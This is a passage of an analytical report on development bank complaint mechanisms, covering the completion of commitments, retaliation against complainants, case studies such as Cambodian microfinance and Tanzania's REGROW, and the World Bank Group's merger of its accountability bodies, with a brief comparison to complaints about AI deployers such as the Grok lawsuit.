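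Accountability Counsel found that the two routes lead to very different commitments. For each of ten types of commitment, the table shows which route most of them came from and how many were complete.

| Commitment | Promised | Main route | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to bank processes | 176 | Compliance review (169) | 109 |
| Guidance notes and manuals | 94 | Compliance review (93) | 55 |
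| Monitoring of project impacts | 85 | Compliance review (73) | 42 |
| Staff training | 39 | Compliance review (37) | 22 |
| Changes to bank policy | 22 | Compliance review (21) | 17 |
| Cash compensation | 69 | Dispute resolution (50) | 35 |
| Community infrastructure | 38 | Dispute resolution (25) | 21 |
| Community safety | 33 | Dispute resolution (20) | 18 |
| Education | 19 | Dispute resolution (17) | 12 |
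| Housing | 11 | Dispute resolution (9) | 5 |

The pattern follows from the purpose of each process. When a compliance review finds that managers broke the bank's rules, they respond by changing procedures, writing a manual or training staff. In mediation, complainants help write the agreement, and they ask for money, wells and houses. Some promises were common after both, such as consultation with affected people, which appears 65 times after compliance reviews and 49 times after mediation.

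A new guidance note does not directly help a family that has lost its field, although several of the complainants the researchers interviewed said they wanted to prevent the same harm to others. Mediation helps complainants more directly, but it can leave the cause of the harm in place. An applicant wrongly rejected by a screening program would likewise have to choose between money for herself and a correction that protects the next applicant, unless the channel could deliver both.

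Mediation may also seem more effective than it is, because it only happens when the company or government agrees to talk. Those that agree may be the most willing to pay, and might have paid something after an investigation too.

People who have been through mediation at the CAO seem fairly satisfied with it. The Task Force on Integration of the World Bank Group Independent Accountability Mechanisms obtained the CAO's surveys on 23 mediated cases from 2017 to 2024. Companies and community members rated the process and the outcome at roughly 7 to 8 out of 10, and campaign groups that had complained gave scores of about 5 to 7. These ratings are more encouraging than the figures on commitments, but the surveys don't include the people whose complaints the CAO turned away.

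### How often projects changed

Complaints have rarely stopped a project. Among about 900 completed commitments, Accountability Counsel counted 109 changes to bank processes but only three project cancellations, three temporary suspensions and 15 other project changes, such as a redesign. These 21 project changes make up just over 2% of the completed commitments. Even if each came from a different complaint, only about 1% of closed complaints would have led to one.

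One of the study's summary tables shows a higher number of completed project changes, 64. This includes 43 "client operational changes", such as improvements to how a company manages environmental risks. These may well reduce harm, but they are not the same as moving a road or cancelling a dam.

The categories can overlap. The researchers defined a process change as a change in guidance documents, implementation strategy or other expectations below the level of formal policy, so some process changes may have altered how a project ran. A new procedure could also affect dozens of later projects if staff follow it, but the count doesn't show whether they did.

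The count of cancellations may also be too low, because the researchers looked for explicit promises. When the World Bank withdrew from the Arun III dam, or when China dropped part of a resettlement project after an investigation, the important event was a decision to leave, not a promise to complainants. But complainants don't always want a cancellation. If the bank leaves and the government builds the project anyway, they lose access to the bank's complaint body.

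### Promises that nobody kept

Of the 1,758 commitments in the full data, banks and their clients had completed 51%. They cancelled 6%, and another 12% were still incomplete when monitoring ended. The remaining 31% or so were planned, under way or of unknown status. The Accountability Console lists fewer commitments, 1,579, of which 865 (55%) are complete.

Banks completed promises about their own operations more often than promises to repair damage. They completed 61% of promises about operations management (processes, policies, manuals and training), compared with 46% for compensation and 40% each for livelihoods and the environment. Managers can issue a manual by themselves, but to pay for lost land they may need a government or company to find the money, identify the owners and agree on a price.

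The bank also loses its influence when the loan ends, which can happen early if the company repays it or the bank cancels it. The bank can then no longer threaten to withhold money until the company keeps its promises. Accountability Counsel heard about early exits in six of the 25 complaints it covered in interviews. The Task Force describes such cases as some of the CAO's most difficult. In 2024 the International Finance Corporation adopted principles for leaving projects responsibly, and it is now testing a framework for remedial action. The Task Force expects these to reduce, but not end, disputes about who should repair the harm after an exit.

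Complainants also wait a long time. The mechanisms do not publish their timelines consistently, but from the data available, Accountability Counsel calculated averages of about four to seven months for deciding eligibility, one to two years for mediation or investigation, and two to four years for monitoring, depending on the mechanism. Monitoring usually takes longer than all the earlier stages combined. Some promises, such as restoring farmland, need years of work, but a complainant may already have waited two years for the promise before waiting several more for the result.

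### Differences between banks

The table shows commitments from the six development bank mechanisms that had the most, excluding the European Investment Bank's. "Unfinished" means incomplete when monitoring ended.

| Mechanism | Commitments | Completed | Planned or under way | Cancelled or unfinished | Status unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAO (World Bank Group, private sector) | 553 | 277 (50%) | 139 | 103 | 34 |
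| Inspection Panel (World Bank) | 412 | 284 (69%) | 25 | 90 | 13 |
| Inter-American Development Bank | 185 | 76 (41%) | 53 | 39 | 17 |
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | 147 | 102 (69%) | 28 | 8 | 9 |
| Asian Development Bank | 143 | 52 (36%) | 22 | 28 | 41 |
| African Development Bank | 87 | 11 (13%) | 16 | 21 | 39 |

The Inspection Panel shares the highest completion rate, but its results deserve the most caution. World Bank managers monitor their own progress, so the evidence for most of the 284 completed commitments comes from reports by the managers whom the Panel had investigated. In one Kenyan resettlement case, management reported that it had completed every action, but community members told Accountability Counsel that it had built only five houses for 14 families who each needed one. The researchers could not check hundreds of other reports like this.

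The Panel has limited power to verify such reports, and it recommended verification of an action plan for the first time in the 2025 financial year, for a project in Togo, according to the Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change*. The World Bank has promised that the rules of its new merged mechanism will follow "non-regression", meaning they should not weaken existing protections. That promise alone would not extend the CAO's stronger monitoring to the projects the Panel now covers.

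The African Development Bank's 13% completion rate reflects missing information as well as broken promises, since nobody outside the bank knows what happened to 39 of the 87 commitments. Its complaint mechanism has a budget of $0.9 million and had 24 open cases at the end of 2025, according to the Task Force. The Inspection Panel has about $5.4 million and 10 open cases. These figures don't establish that the African mechanism can't afford to follow up. The Task Force warns against simply dividing budgets by cases, because some cases require much more work than others.

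The ranking of regions depends on what the researchers counted. Eligible complaints in East Asia and the Pacific were more likely than those elsewhere to lead to at least one completed commitment, but only 35% of all commitments there were complete, the lowest rate of any region. Complaints in Europe and Central Asia were less likely to produce any results, but the completion rate was the highest, at 60%. Complainants need both figures to judge their chances, and a bank could report only the more favourable one.

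### Harm that never enters the count

The Inspection Panel's caseload is small for an institution that works all over the world. According to its *Cases Receipt*, it has received 192 complaints from 58 countries since it opened, registered 133 and investigated 43. It has therefore investigated about 22% of the complaints it received and 32% of those it registered. In the 2025 financial year it processed eight new complaints and registered six. The CAO, which has simpler entry tests, had 46 open cases in the 2026 financial year.

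Far more people complain to the World Bank's own managers than to the Panel. Since 2016 the Bank has run a Grievance Redress Service, which the Task Force says handles hundreds of complaints a year. Some people may never need the Panel because this service settles their problem quickly. But it publishes little about individual complaints, so outsiders can't tell how many it resolves, or whether managers settle small grievances in ways that hide a larger fault.

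The Panel fears that easier entry tests would flood it with cases the service now handles. The Task Force disagrees, and sees the service's large caseload as a sign that managers can resolve many complaints and that people are willing to work with them. Without results from the service, neither side can show that it is right.

Accountability Counsel counted commitments only from complaints that had gone through mediation or an investigation, so it also left out informal settlements. Its successes probably do not include the Bangladeshi island farmers, although their complaint led to compensation guidelines. Leaving out informal settlements matters considerably for the World Bank, because the Panel closes complaints outside its formal process as often as within it. The true share of complaints that achieved something must therefore be higher than 14%, but nobody knows by how much.

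The largest gap in the percentages above is that they leave out people who never complained, and the reporting rate is unknown. Some projects attract repeated complaints. The CAO has received at least 11 about one gold mine in Peru, according to Araabi. But the method that Liu and colleagues used for fallen trees would not work well here, because people living near a mine may hear about the complaint body from one another and so not report independently. To estimate the reporting rate, independent inspectors would have to visit a random sample of projects, including ones that have never attracted a complaint.

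## Barriers to complaining and retaliation against complainants

Some communities harmed by a development bank's project never complain because they think it is too dangerous, according to *Silenced by Fear* (2025), by Mosenda of Accountability Counsel. Where people did complain, researchers and complaint bodies have found reports of threats or worse in anywhere from about two in five to more than four in five cases.

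### How many complainants report retaliation

The highest figure comes from Accountability Counsel, whose 45 interviews covered 25 complaints. In 21 of these (84%), interviewees described retaliation, violence or threats of violence. Human Rights Watch's *At Your Own Risk* (2015) reports that complainants in 18 of 34 World Bank Group cases (53%) said someone had threatened or punished them for criticising the project. In two more cases, complainants attributed the threats or punishment to their wider activism.

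Neither sample can give a rate of retaliation for all complaints. Accountability Counsel concentrated on complaints that had led banks to make promises, because it wanted to know whether the banks had kept them. Such complaints tend to last for years, which leaves more time for retaliation. The interviews also leaned towards communities with support from campaign groups, and the researchers counted any violence or threats mentioned, whether or not the complaint had provoked them. In Nepal, for example, police arrested dozens of people during protests against a power line.

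Human Rights Watch wrote to everyone it could identify who had complained to the Inspection Panel or the CAO since 2000, and received substantive replies about 34 cases. That is a fairer starting point, but people chose whether to reply. Those who had been threatened had more reason to answer a human rights organisation, but also more reason to be afraid of doing so. Even if the 34 cases had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been between 37% and 69%.

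The complaint bodies' own records avoid the sampling problem because they cover every case. According to the United Nations Secretary-General's 2025 report on reprisals, the Inspection Panel had handled 152 cases by April 2025. Sixty-two (41%) included allegations of retaliation and 75 (49%) included requests for confidentiality. Forty-seven had both, so 90 (59%) had at least one. The CAO's figures are similar. An earlier United Nations report gives 43% for the year to June 2021, and a 2024 independent review for the CAO by the consultant Adam Shapiro found concerns about retaliation in just under half of about 50 current cases.

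These are still allegations. The Inspection Panel's December 2021 report on retaliation, *Right to Be Heard*, covers retaliation for any criticism of a project under review, as well as for complaints to the Panel. The Panel notes that it did not investigate or confirm some of the allegations, and that it has no duty to check them. The CAO also takes such reports at face value, which frustrated some of the bank staff Shapiro interviewed. But the recorded numbers could just as easily be too low, because frightened people may not tell a complaint body about threats.

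A reasonable estimate is therefore that retaliation comes up in about two in five World Bank Group complaints. This doesn't show how often fear prevents a complaint, and a low count of retaliation reports can be a bad sign. Suppose officials in one district harass complainants, but 20 people still complain and five of them report threats. In the next district, officials jail the first person to complain, and only one other person dares to. The second district has fewer reports of retaliation because intimidation stopped more people from complaining. Ilze Brands Kehris, a senior UN human rights official, gave a similar warning when she presented the Secretary-General's report, according to ISHR, a human rights organisation.

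### From blacklists to prison

Retaliation can take the form of lawsuits, blacklists and threats at work as well as violence. In Armenia, the company behind the Amulsar gold mine filed more than 20 defamation suits against activists, journalists and members of parliament. One defendant, sued over interviews and Facebook posts, told Accountability Counsel that the case had already lasted five years. In Morocco, a complainant described a blacklist, kept for ten years, of people companies won't hire because they make trouble. Human Rights Watch also recorded threats to dismiss critics, cut their benefits or give them more work.

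Other complainants feared for their lives. A community leader in Ecuador told Accountability Counsel about being followed, summoned to the Attorney General's office and threatened with death. After a warning to get out, the leader left the country within two days, while the complaint was still under review. By the time of the interview, the leader had been away for four years.

According to Human Rights Watch, the Inspection Panel has come across cases in which World Bank staff or consultants allegedly pressed communities to withdraw complaints or not to file them. Campaign groups told Shapiro that members of the World Bank Group's board had pushed for complaints to be dropped, and he recommended an internal investigation.

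One of the people punished was an interpreter the Panel had hired to help it speak to people affected by a Bank project in a country with heavy government surveillance. Human Rights Watch withheld the names of the country and the project to protect those involved. The Panel told Human Rights Watch that, as precautions, it chose its route each morning, shared it only with its own team, and kept names and locations out of its report. But a team member said they had never discussed the risk of surveillance, and the published report included a photograph of the interpreter with members of the community.

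Two weeks after the report came out, security forces arrested the interpreter. Several days later, armed police brought him to his house in chains and took computers, cameras and documents. At least one computer may have contained the identities of people who had spoken to the Panel in confidence. Bank officials said they raised the arrest privately with the government, but within weeks the Bank gave the same government a new loan. The interpreter was still in prison without charge when Human Rights Watch published its findings in June 2015. The Panel had asked the Bank's management to intervene and had discussed security with the complainants' representatives, but had not checked on the people it interviewed. Human Rights Watch (2015) reported that the World Bank Group, when asked how it prevents and responds to retaliation, replied that it "is not a human rights tribunal".

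In Uganda, the government took action against organisations that helped complainants. In September 2011 the charity Oxfam published a report, researched with a local group called the Uganda Land Alliance, on evictions around the plantations of the New Forests Company. The company was backed by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's main private-sector lender. In December the two organisations and several community representatives complained to the CAO. In April 2012 Uganda's interior ministry began investigating both organisations and accused them of inciting violence against the company. A government board then recommended withdrawing their permits unless they took "corrective action", and told them to retract the report and apologise to the president.

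The Uganda Land Alliance at first stood by the report. In June 2012, facing closure, it published an apology for misunderstandings and for inaccurate statements that the media might have made. "We are very cautious about what we say," a staff member later told Human Rights Watch. The government had attacked the report before anyone complained to the CAO, so the complaint cannot have been the only cause. But the CAO's progress reports did not mention the threats, even though the Ugandan press had reported them widely. The World Bank's country manager at the time said the Bank left matters of free speech to donor governments, and that the alliance had never asked it for help.

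### Obstacles that need no threats

Many people don't complain even though no one has threatened them. Some don't know a complaint body exists. Others have heard of one but don't realise it is independent of the bank, or assume the bank's local staff will pass their names to the government. The CAO accepts complaints by phone, text message or WhatsApp, or in person during a site visit. But the form on its website suits people who write easily and have a computer, and Shapiro thought its formality might put people off.

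Language is still a barrier after a complaint has started a process. A representative of the communities near the Bujagali dam in Uganda told Accountability Counsel that they had been through four complaint processes, and that most of the documents were still in English, which few of them could read. Bank staff also often hold meetings in city hotels, which villagers may be unable to reach or afford. In Kenya, people resettled for the Olkaria geothermal project said they could not take part in such meetings.

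Complainants can also wait a long time without hearing anything. One community had heard nothing from the CAO for more than 18 months and believed that its case was over, but the researchers looked it up during the interview and found that it was still under review. In Georgia, people affected by the Shuakhevi hydropower project recalled that a man from the Asian Development Bank had promised to clarify an issue within a week. They had been waiting for eight years. A slow process also favours the company, which can more easily wait. Campaign groups told Shapiro that some companies seemed to have prolonged mediation to show other lenders that they were dealing with complaints.

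Representatives can also shut out the people they are supposed to speak for. At Olkaria, the company appointed most members of the committee that represented the community in the resettlement, and interviewees said the company bribed some of them. The committee had Maasai members but no Samburu or Turkana, who also lived there. In Morocco, only male heads of household spoke for people affected by a road project. A complaint body that deals only with such representatives may hear that everyone is satisfied, and its records will leave out the people it most needs to hear from. Its staff could check with little effort by meeting excluded groups separately or interviewing a few households at random.

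Complainants may be unfamiliar with mediation. Those at the Nenskra dam in Georgia settled disputes through traditions based on honour and spirituality, and one told Accountability Counsel that they would not take part in mediation based on each side's interests.

### Help, and what it costs the helpers

Campaign groups help people overcome many of these obstacles. They tell communities which bank is involved, translate letters, explain the rules and prepare people to negotiate. Most complainants Accountability Counsel interviewed said they could not have managed without such help. One Cambodian complainant believed that the community would otherwise have been evicted.

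These accounts are consistent with supported complaints getting better results, but they can't show how much of the difference arises because the groups choose strong cases. A fair test is possible, because groups often receive more requests than their staff can handle. They could choose by lottery among complaints they consider equally suitable, and compare the results of those they took on with those they turned away.

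Relying on these groups is risky because governments can close them. According to Mosenda, Ugandan authorities suspended Witness Radio and 53 other organisations. Witness Radio had helped people evicted for a World Bank-financed drainage channel. The authorities also suspended a group that had supported complainants about an irrigation project. A case can also take up a small organisation's time for years. Shapiro suggested that the banks' complaint bodies pay into an independent fund so that every complainant could have an experienced supporter, as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. Supporters would still need protection, and the fund would have to be independent enough for complainants to trust it.

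### Why confidentiality is not enough

The Inspection Panel issued guidelines on retaliation in 2016, and was the first complaint body to do so, according to Devex. The CAO followed in 2018. The main protection is still confidential filing, not anonymity. According to the *IFC MIGA Complaint Pathfinder*, complainants must identify themselves to the complaint body, although a representative can deal with the CAO on their behalf. In *Addressing Concerns of Reprisals*, the CAO also promises to assess risks throughout a case and to plan any response with the consent of the person at risk.

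In a small village, neighbours and officials may easily guess who complained. Mosenda describes two complaints in Uganda where confidentiality did not protect the complainants. After one, about a drainage channel, police arrested complainants and their representatives, and some faced criminal charges. In the other, an irrigation case that members of the Paten clan brought to the African Development Bank, at least 16 people suffered gunshot wounds. The clan had also campaigned publicly, so confidential filing alone was unlikely to hide it. Mosenda also argues that complaint bodies tend to assess the risks only after retaliation has begun, and often depend on the government or company complained about to guarantee complainants' safety.

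Confidentiality can also make it harder to protect complainants. The CAO knows who is in danger but has little power to help, while the IFC, which has power over the company because it provides the money, often doesn't know whom to protect. CAO staff told Shapiro that "telling IFC means telling 20 people", while IFC staff complained that the CAO would not even say how many people had received threats. Another bank's complaint body, working on the same case as the CAO, could not respond to the threats for about a year while the two agreed on how to share confidential information. Shapiro proposed that each side name one contact person, who would discuss threats separately from the complaint and share only what the complainant had agreed to.

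Banks can reduce retaliation when they use their power over clients. Accountability Counsel reports that intimidation at Bujagali stopped immediately after the World Bank sent its client a strongly worded letter. Communities near Cambodia's airports and in a case about the palm oil company Wilmar also reported fewer threats once banks or complaint bodies became involved. But in the Cambodian case, the conditions for taking part in the process also restricted protests, and a complainant said this made the CAO seem to side with the authorities.

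These successes are a handful of accounts, and threats sometimes fade by themselves, but an immediate change after a letter is hard to explain otherwise. The Bujagali letter went to a client that needed the Bank's goodwill, whereas the government that imprisoned the Panel's interpreter learned that it could do so and still receive a loan. But a bank can influence governments too. When police in Chad arrested an opposition leader who had complained to the Panel in 2001, the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, intervened with the country's leadership and publicly reported what he had done. Human Rights Watch found that by 2015 such interventions had been replaced by private conversations at best. The Inspection Panel disagrees, and described its own and management's responses as prompt and consistent.

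### When the deployer controls your job, benefits or account

An AI system's deployer can retaliate without police if the complainant has an ongoing relationship with it and something to lose. An employer can cut the shifts of a warehouse worker who complains about scheduling software, an agency can stop payments to a benefit claimant who disputes a fraud score, and a platform can close the account of a user who reports its chatbot. A rejected job applicant has less to fear, but if other employers use the same screening provider and learn of the complaint, she could face something like the Moroccan blacklist.

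Such retaliation may also be harder to see than an arrest. If a delivery platform offers a courier fewer jobs after he complains, he can't easily tell whether it is punishing him or whether demand has fallen. Complainants can't always stay anonymous, either. Someone who wants a decision reversed has to say whom it affected, and the EU's AI Office also requires complainants to identify themselves. But someone who only wants to report a fault, such as a chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong advice, could do so anonymously without making the report less useful.

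Ashley St. Clair, an American influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, says that his social media platform, X, penalised her for reporting sexual images of her made with Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI. The images began appearing on X in 2025. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, she says that X first told her the images did not break its rules, and later promised not to allow any use or alteration of her image without her consent. She alleges that it then took away her premium subscription and verification mark and stopped her from earning money from an account with a million followers. Her lawsuit also accuses X of putting warning labels on her replies to Grok and reducing her account's reach while leaving the images up, according to The Independent.

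St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). When asked about her allegations, xAI answered only "Legacy Media Lies". By 28 January the case was before a federal court in New York, according to Fortune (2026). Even if X acted after she complained, that would not prove the complaint was the reason, and the evidence that could settle this is mostly in the company's records. St. Clair is also far from a typical complainant, since few users have her audience, the means to sue, or a personal connection to the owner. But most users would find it at least as hard to show why a platform had reduced their reach.

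The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) gives some protection against this to people who find work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. Many of its rules on algorithms apply to the self-employed as well as to employees. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

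The directive also requires member states to protect workers and their representatives from adverse treatment after a complaint, and to ban dismissals for using the rights it grants. A courier who believes that a platform closed his account because he complained can demand its reasons in writing. If he shows a court facts that suggest retaliation, such as a closure a few days after the complaint, the platform must prove that it had another reason. Shifting the burden of proof helps the courier because the platform has the data. But the shift applies to dismissals and their equivalents, so a courier who merely receives fewer offers may still have to prove the connection himself.

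Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact one another and their representatives, and must not monitor it. That could help couriers discover that several of them lost work after complaining, a pattern none of them could have shown alone. The directive covers only platform work, so it doesn't help benefit claimants or ordinary social media users. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so courts have had little chance to test whether the protections work.

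## Findings that changed projects and findings that were overruled

Some complainants get past all these barriers, and investigators agree with them. But the people who must act on the findings are often the ones whose work the investigators criticised. The results range from a bank dropping out of a project to a board declaring that its investigators were wrong.

### Qinghai, China

In 1999 the World Bank was preparing to help China move about 58,000 poor farmers to Dulan, a county in Qinghai province where Tibetan and Mongolian herders lived. That June the International Campaign for Tibet, a Washington advocacy group, complained to the Inspection Panel on behalf of people in the area. The Bank's board approved the loan a few days later, but held back the money for the Qinghai part until the Panel had examined it.

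In 2000 the Panel found that managers had broken several of the Bank's policies, including by putting the project in a risk category that did not require a full environmental assessment. Management offered to do further studies, but the United States and several other large shareholders opposed the project. When the board would not let it go ahead without another vote, China withdrew the Qinghai component and said it would pay for the resettlement with its own money.

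The complaint arrived before the Bank had paid for anyone to move, so the board could still refuse the money. But people in Dulan could no longer complain to the Panel about whatever China did next.

### Olkaria, Kenya

In 2014, Maasai families at Olkaria, in Kenya's Rift Valley, complained after the power company KenGen had moved them to make way for a geothermal project. The World Bank and the European Investment Bank had helped finance the project. In 2015, the Inspection Panel found that the World Bank had broken its resettlement rules. Mediation led by the European Investment Bank's complaint body produced an agreement in 2016.

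Nobody overruled the Panel in this case, but residents and management disagreed about whether the banks and the company had kept their promises. Management reported every action complete, while residents said nine houses were missing from the resettlement. The residents had won a finding and an agreement, but no independent body had a duty to visit the site and count the houses.

### REGROW, Tanzania

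REGROW was a $150 million World Bank project to develop tourism in the national parks of southern Tanzania. In June 2023 two people living near Ruaha National Park complained to the Inspection Panel, with support from the Oakland Institute, an American advocacy group. They alleged that rangers had killed villagers and seized cattle, and that the government planned to evict communities to enlarge the park.

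The board approved an investigation in November 2023. The Bank suspended payments in April 2024, before the Panel had finished. The Panel delivered its report that September and concluded that the Bank had planned and supervised the project badly. It also found that the project had raised the risk of violence between rangers and villagers by strengthening the park authority, and that managers had failed to recognise this. In November the government asked the Bank to cancel the rest of the project.

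The board approved an action plan in April 2025, five months after the cancellation. The plan relied on assurances from the government and on support for livelihoods around the park. The Oakland Institute objected that families would get no compensation for their losses. In March 2026 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported that an advocacy group had filed a new formal grievance, claiming that the Bank had failed to address the harm.

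The Bank stopped paying before it had any findings, and the findings then led to a plan that did not satisfy the complainants. The complaint probably contributed to the suspension, but the Oakland Institute was also campaigning in public, and we can't tell from the sequence of events how much each contributed.

### Microfinance in Cambodia

In February 2022 two Cambodian groups, LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia, complained to the CAO on behalf of 18 people with microfinance loans, small loans to people whom ordinary banks usually turn away. The IFC had financed all six lenders, directly or through funds. According to the CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC's Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025), the average loan grew from $409 in 2006, two-thirds of the country's annual output per person, to $4,578 in 2023, almost twice the annual output per person. The lenders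 relied heavily on land as security.

Fifteen of the 18 told the CAO that their livelihoods had suffered after they sold farmland or other assets to repay their debts. Ten had taken children out of school, and in every case the children went to work. All but one said lenders' staff had threatened them, for instance with police involvement or the sale of their land below its value. Those who had tried the lenders' own complaint procedures said this led to more threats.

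The CAO concluded that the IFC had broken its Sustainability Policy, which commits it to "do no harm" and to ensure that the costs of development do not fall disproportionately on the poor. The IFC knew the risk of over-indebtedness in Cambodia, having warned of it in a 2015 paper, yet it did not require the lenders to identify and protect vulnerable borrowers. It also confirmed that the lenders had complaint procedures but did not check whether they worked.

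The IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026) accepts that the harms were serious but disputes their cause. Many complainants had borrowed from several lenders, including some with no connection to the IFC. Because the complainants' names were confidential, the lenders could not review the loans. This limits the evidence, since the CAO relied largely on the borrowers' own accounts. However, wider studies of Cambodian microfinance had found the same kinds of harm.

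The IFC and the CAO disagreed mainly about what the Sustainability Policy covers. The IFC said it covers a financed business's effects on workers and the surrounding community. On this view, if someone borrows money to grow cassava, the business is the cassava field, not the loan. The IFC considered borrowers to be customers, whom it protects through separate principles for responsible lending. The CAO replied that the policy covers all social effects it does not specifically exclude, and that it does not exclude borrowers.

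The CAO and the IFC also disagreed about the list of activities that the IFC refuses to finance. The list mentions microfinance by name and rules out activities that intrude on Indigenous people's land without their documented consent. Seven of the complainants were Indigenous and had sold plots that overlapped with communal land. The IFC argued that the list concerns what borrowers do with a loan, and that five of the seven had sold to members of their own community. It also warned that lenders might respond to the CAO's interpretation by refusing Indigenous customers.

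There are arguments for both interpretations of the policy. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Asian Development Bank share the IFC's narrow view of consumer protection, while the European Investment Bank takes a broader one. Oddly, the narrow view would allow a complaint to the CAO from a neighbour harmed by the cassava field, but not from the borrower who lost the field to pay the debt.

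According to the CAO, the IFC's separate principles did not fill this gap because the IFC did not monitor whether lenders followed them after it invested. The IFC says it makes annual visits and checks sample loan files, but accepts that the investigation confirmed a need for stronger monitoring.

On 23 June 2026, more than four years after the complaint, the IFC's board approved management's response and "recognized that there has been no policy noncompliance" (IFC 2026). The announcement, published the next day, does not explain why the board preferred management's interpretation. In June 2023, management had tried to prevent the investigation by asking the board to review the CAO's decision to open it, but it withdrew the request a month later, according to the case history in CAO's *Cambodia*.

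In February management had declined to present an action plan because it saw no breach to correct. The board nevertheless approved a "Special Management Action Plan" for the 18 complainants, which the CAO will monitor. The IFC will hire a facilitator to help them, for example by arranging deferred repayments or adjusted interest. It will also support a financial ombudsman for Cambodia and improve a certification programme for about 65,000 credit officers. The CAO had recommended a wider programme for indebted borrowers, which could include cancelling debt. The board's announcement lists neither debt cancellation nor compensation for land already sold.

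The IFC had planned to take the 18 cases through the lenders' own complaint procedures with help from an independent consultant, or to national bodies if the borrowers preferred. The IFC said the complainants welcomed this plan. One national body, the Financial Consumer Center, received 276 complaints between January and September 2025 and resolved 81% of them, but that figure does not show how many borrowers got better terms.

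The board's other decisions did more to hinder the detection of harm. It ordered the CAO to suspend its ongoing cases about consumer protection in microfinance and to accept no new ones until the board had discussed the policy, according to CAO (2026). Until then, a borrower who loses land to a lender can't bring a case to the CAO, however strong the evidence. The announcement lists ten related cases, nine in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. The CAO was to ask 11 other Cambodian complainants whether they would take the same help as the 18 instead of an investigation.

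Janine Ferretti, the CAO's director general, resigned the day after the board announced its decision. She wrote in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (Ferretti, 2026) that she had decided to leave "in the wake of the Board's decision". In its reply, the board thanked her and reaffirmed "the importance of a strong, independent accountability mechanism", but did not discuss the Cambodian case (IFC, 2026).

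Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) called the decision a "coup" against the CAO. Dooley's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026) reported that more than 60 organisations and experts described it as a dangerous precedent. In CENTRAL's *Indigenous Communities, CSOs Tell World Bank* (2026), Indigenous communities and their supporters asked the World Bank Group to reverse the decision. Amoako and Pearson, writing in TriplePundit, fear that the board will exclude other subjects next.

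It has not yet done so. On 10 July 2026, CAO announced that the same board had approved an action plan after an investigation of the Karot hydropower project in Pakistan. Danny Bradlow and David Hunter, two legal scholars who helped to establish the Inspection Panel, say in an article for IPS that the IFC ignored an earlier CAO finding about an Indian coal plant. In Cambodia, the board went further and formally declared that the breach had not happened.

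### Merging the complaint bodies

On 8 June, two weeks before the decision on Cambodia, the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge the group's three complaint bodies. The World Bank said the merger was meant to simplify the process for complainants and reduce fragmentation across the group. The new Independent Accountability Mechanism will investigate, mediate and advise, and its head will report to the boards rather than to management.

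There is a reasonable case for integrating the World Bank Group's complaint bodies, because when the group's public and private arms finance the same project, villagers may not know which body to approach or which rules apply. Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability* argues for integration combined with strong policies, because the present system too often fails to deliver a remedy. It cites a Bolivian road project, where the Inspection Panel blamed management for harm but communities still report no redress.

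Many of the objections are about timing and control. The boards asked the Task Force to help them decide whether to integrate the bodies, as well as how, according to the World Bank's *Task Force Mandate* (2026). Amoako of Accountability Counsel replied that the existing bodies mostly work well and that "integration isn't strictly needed", according to the organisation's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms*. In Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), Dustin Schäfer of the German organisation Urgewald complains that the boards published the Task Force's final report only after they had voted, so outside groups could not check what had changed since the draft. He also objects that the boards approved the structure before anyone had written the policy that will govern it.

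The CAO would also have preferred to settle common policies first. But in its *Statement on the Draft Report on Integration* (2026), it warned that writing them now could weaken protections and take staff away from cases. If the boards went ahead, it suggested starting with a transitional structure.

Experts also disagreed about who should be in charge. Bradlow and Hunter wanted one body for mediation and another for investigations, the second led by a panel of three, because they thought three people could resist pressure better than one. The CAO thought two bodies would compete for money and share information poorly, and pointed out that the Inter-American Development Bank had tried a complaint mechanism with two heads and abandoned it. The boards chose a single head. Bradlow and Hunter's concern about pressure looks stronger after Cambodia, although it isn't clear that a panel of three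 would have changed the board's decision.

Sixty organisations asked for an open process to select the next head of the CAO (Accountability Counsel, 2026, *60 Civil Society Organizations Call on the World Bank Group*). On 4 November the boards appointed Um Woo-chong, a former senior manager at the Asian Development Bank, to head the CAO from 18 January 2027 (Choi, 2026, *World Bank taps 2nd Korean vice president*). Until then, Ibrahim James Pam, who chairs the Inspection Panel, is also running the CAO.

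When it announced the merger, the World Bank said the existing bodies would keep their mandates and that "no active or pending cases will be affected." Within a month, the IFC's board suspended the microfinance cases. The suspension was a separate decision, so it did not strictly break the promise, but it shows how little the promise protected complainants.

The pledge of non-regression has a similar weakness, because the new mechanism could keep every power of the old ones and still have less to investigate if the rules it enforces become narrower. The IFC is revising its Sustainability Framework, which includes the Sustainability Policy, and the board has said it will decide during that revision whether the framework should protect microfinance borrowers. People can also lose access on individual projects. Amoako and Pearson report that the board approved a hydropower project in Bhutan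 this year on terms that removed local people's access to the CAO, although the IFC is one of the financiers.

### When the bank leaves

A bank that cancels a loan stops contributing to further harm, but it can no longer threaten to withhold money until someone repairs the harm already done. Cancelling therefore works best before the damage occurs, as in Qinghai, and worst when people need something repaired.

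Selling shares creates the same problem. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026) describes communities in the Philippines harmed by coal plants that a local bank financed. The IFC owned part of that bank but sold its remaining shares in 2025, and the communities are still seeking a remedy.

A bank can reduce the problem by suspending payments instead of cancelling the loan, and resuming them only if repairs are made. In Tanzania the World Bank suspended payments first, but the government could give up the rest of the money. A larger lender may have other ways to persuade a client. The CAO suggested that a merged mechanism could draw on the whole World Bank Group, including its lending to governments, when a private client has left or refuses to cooperate.

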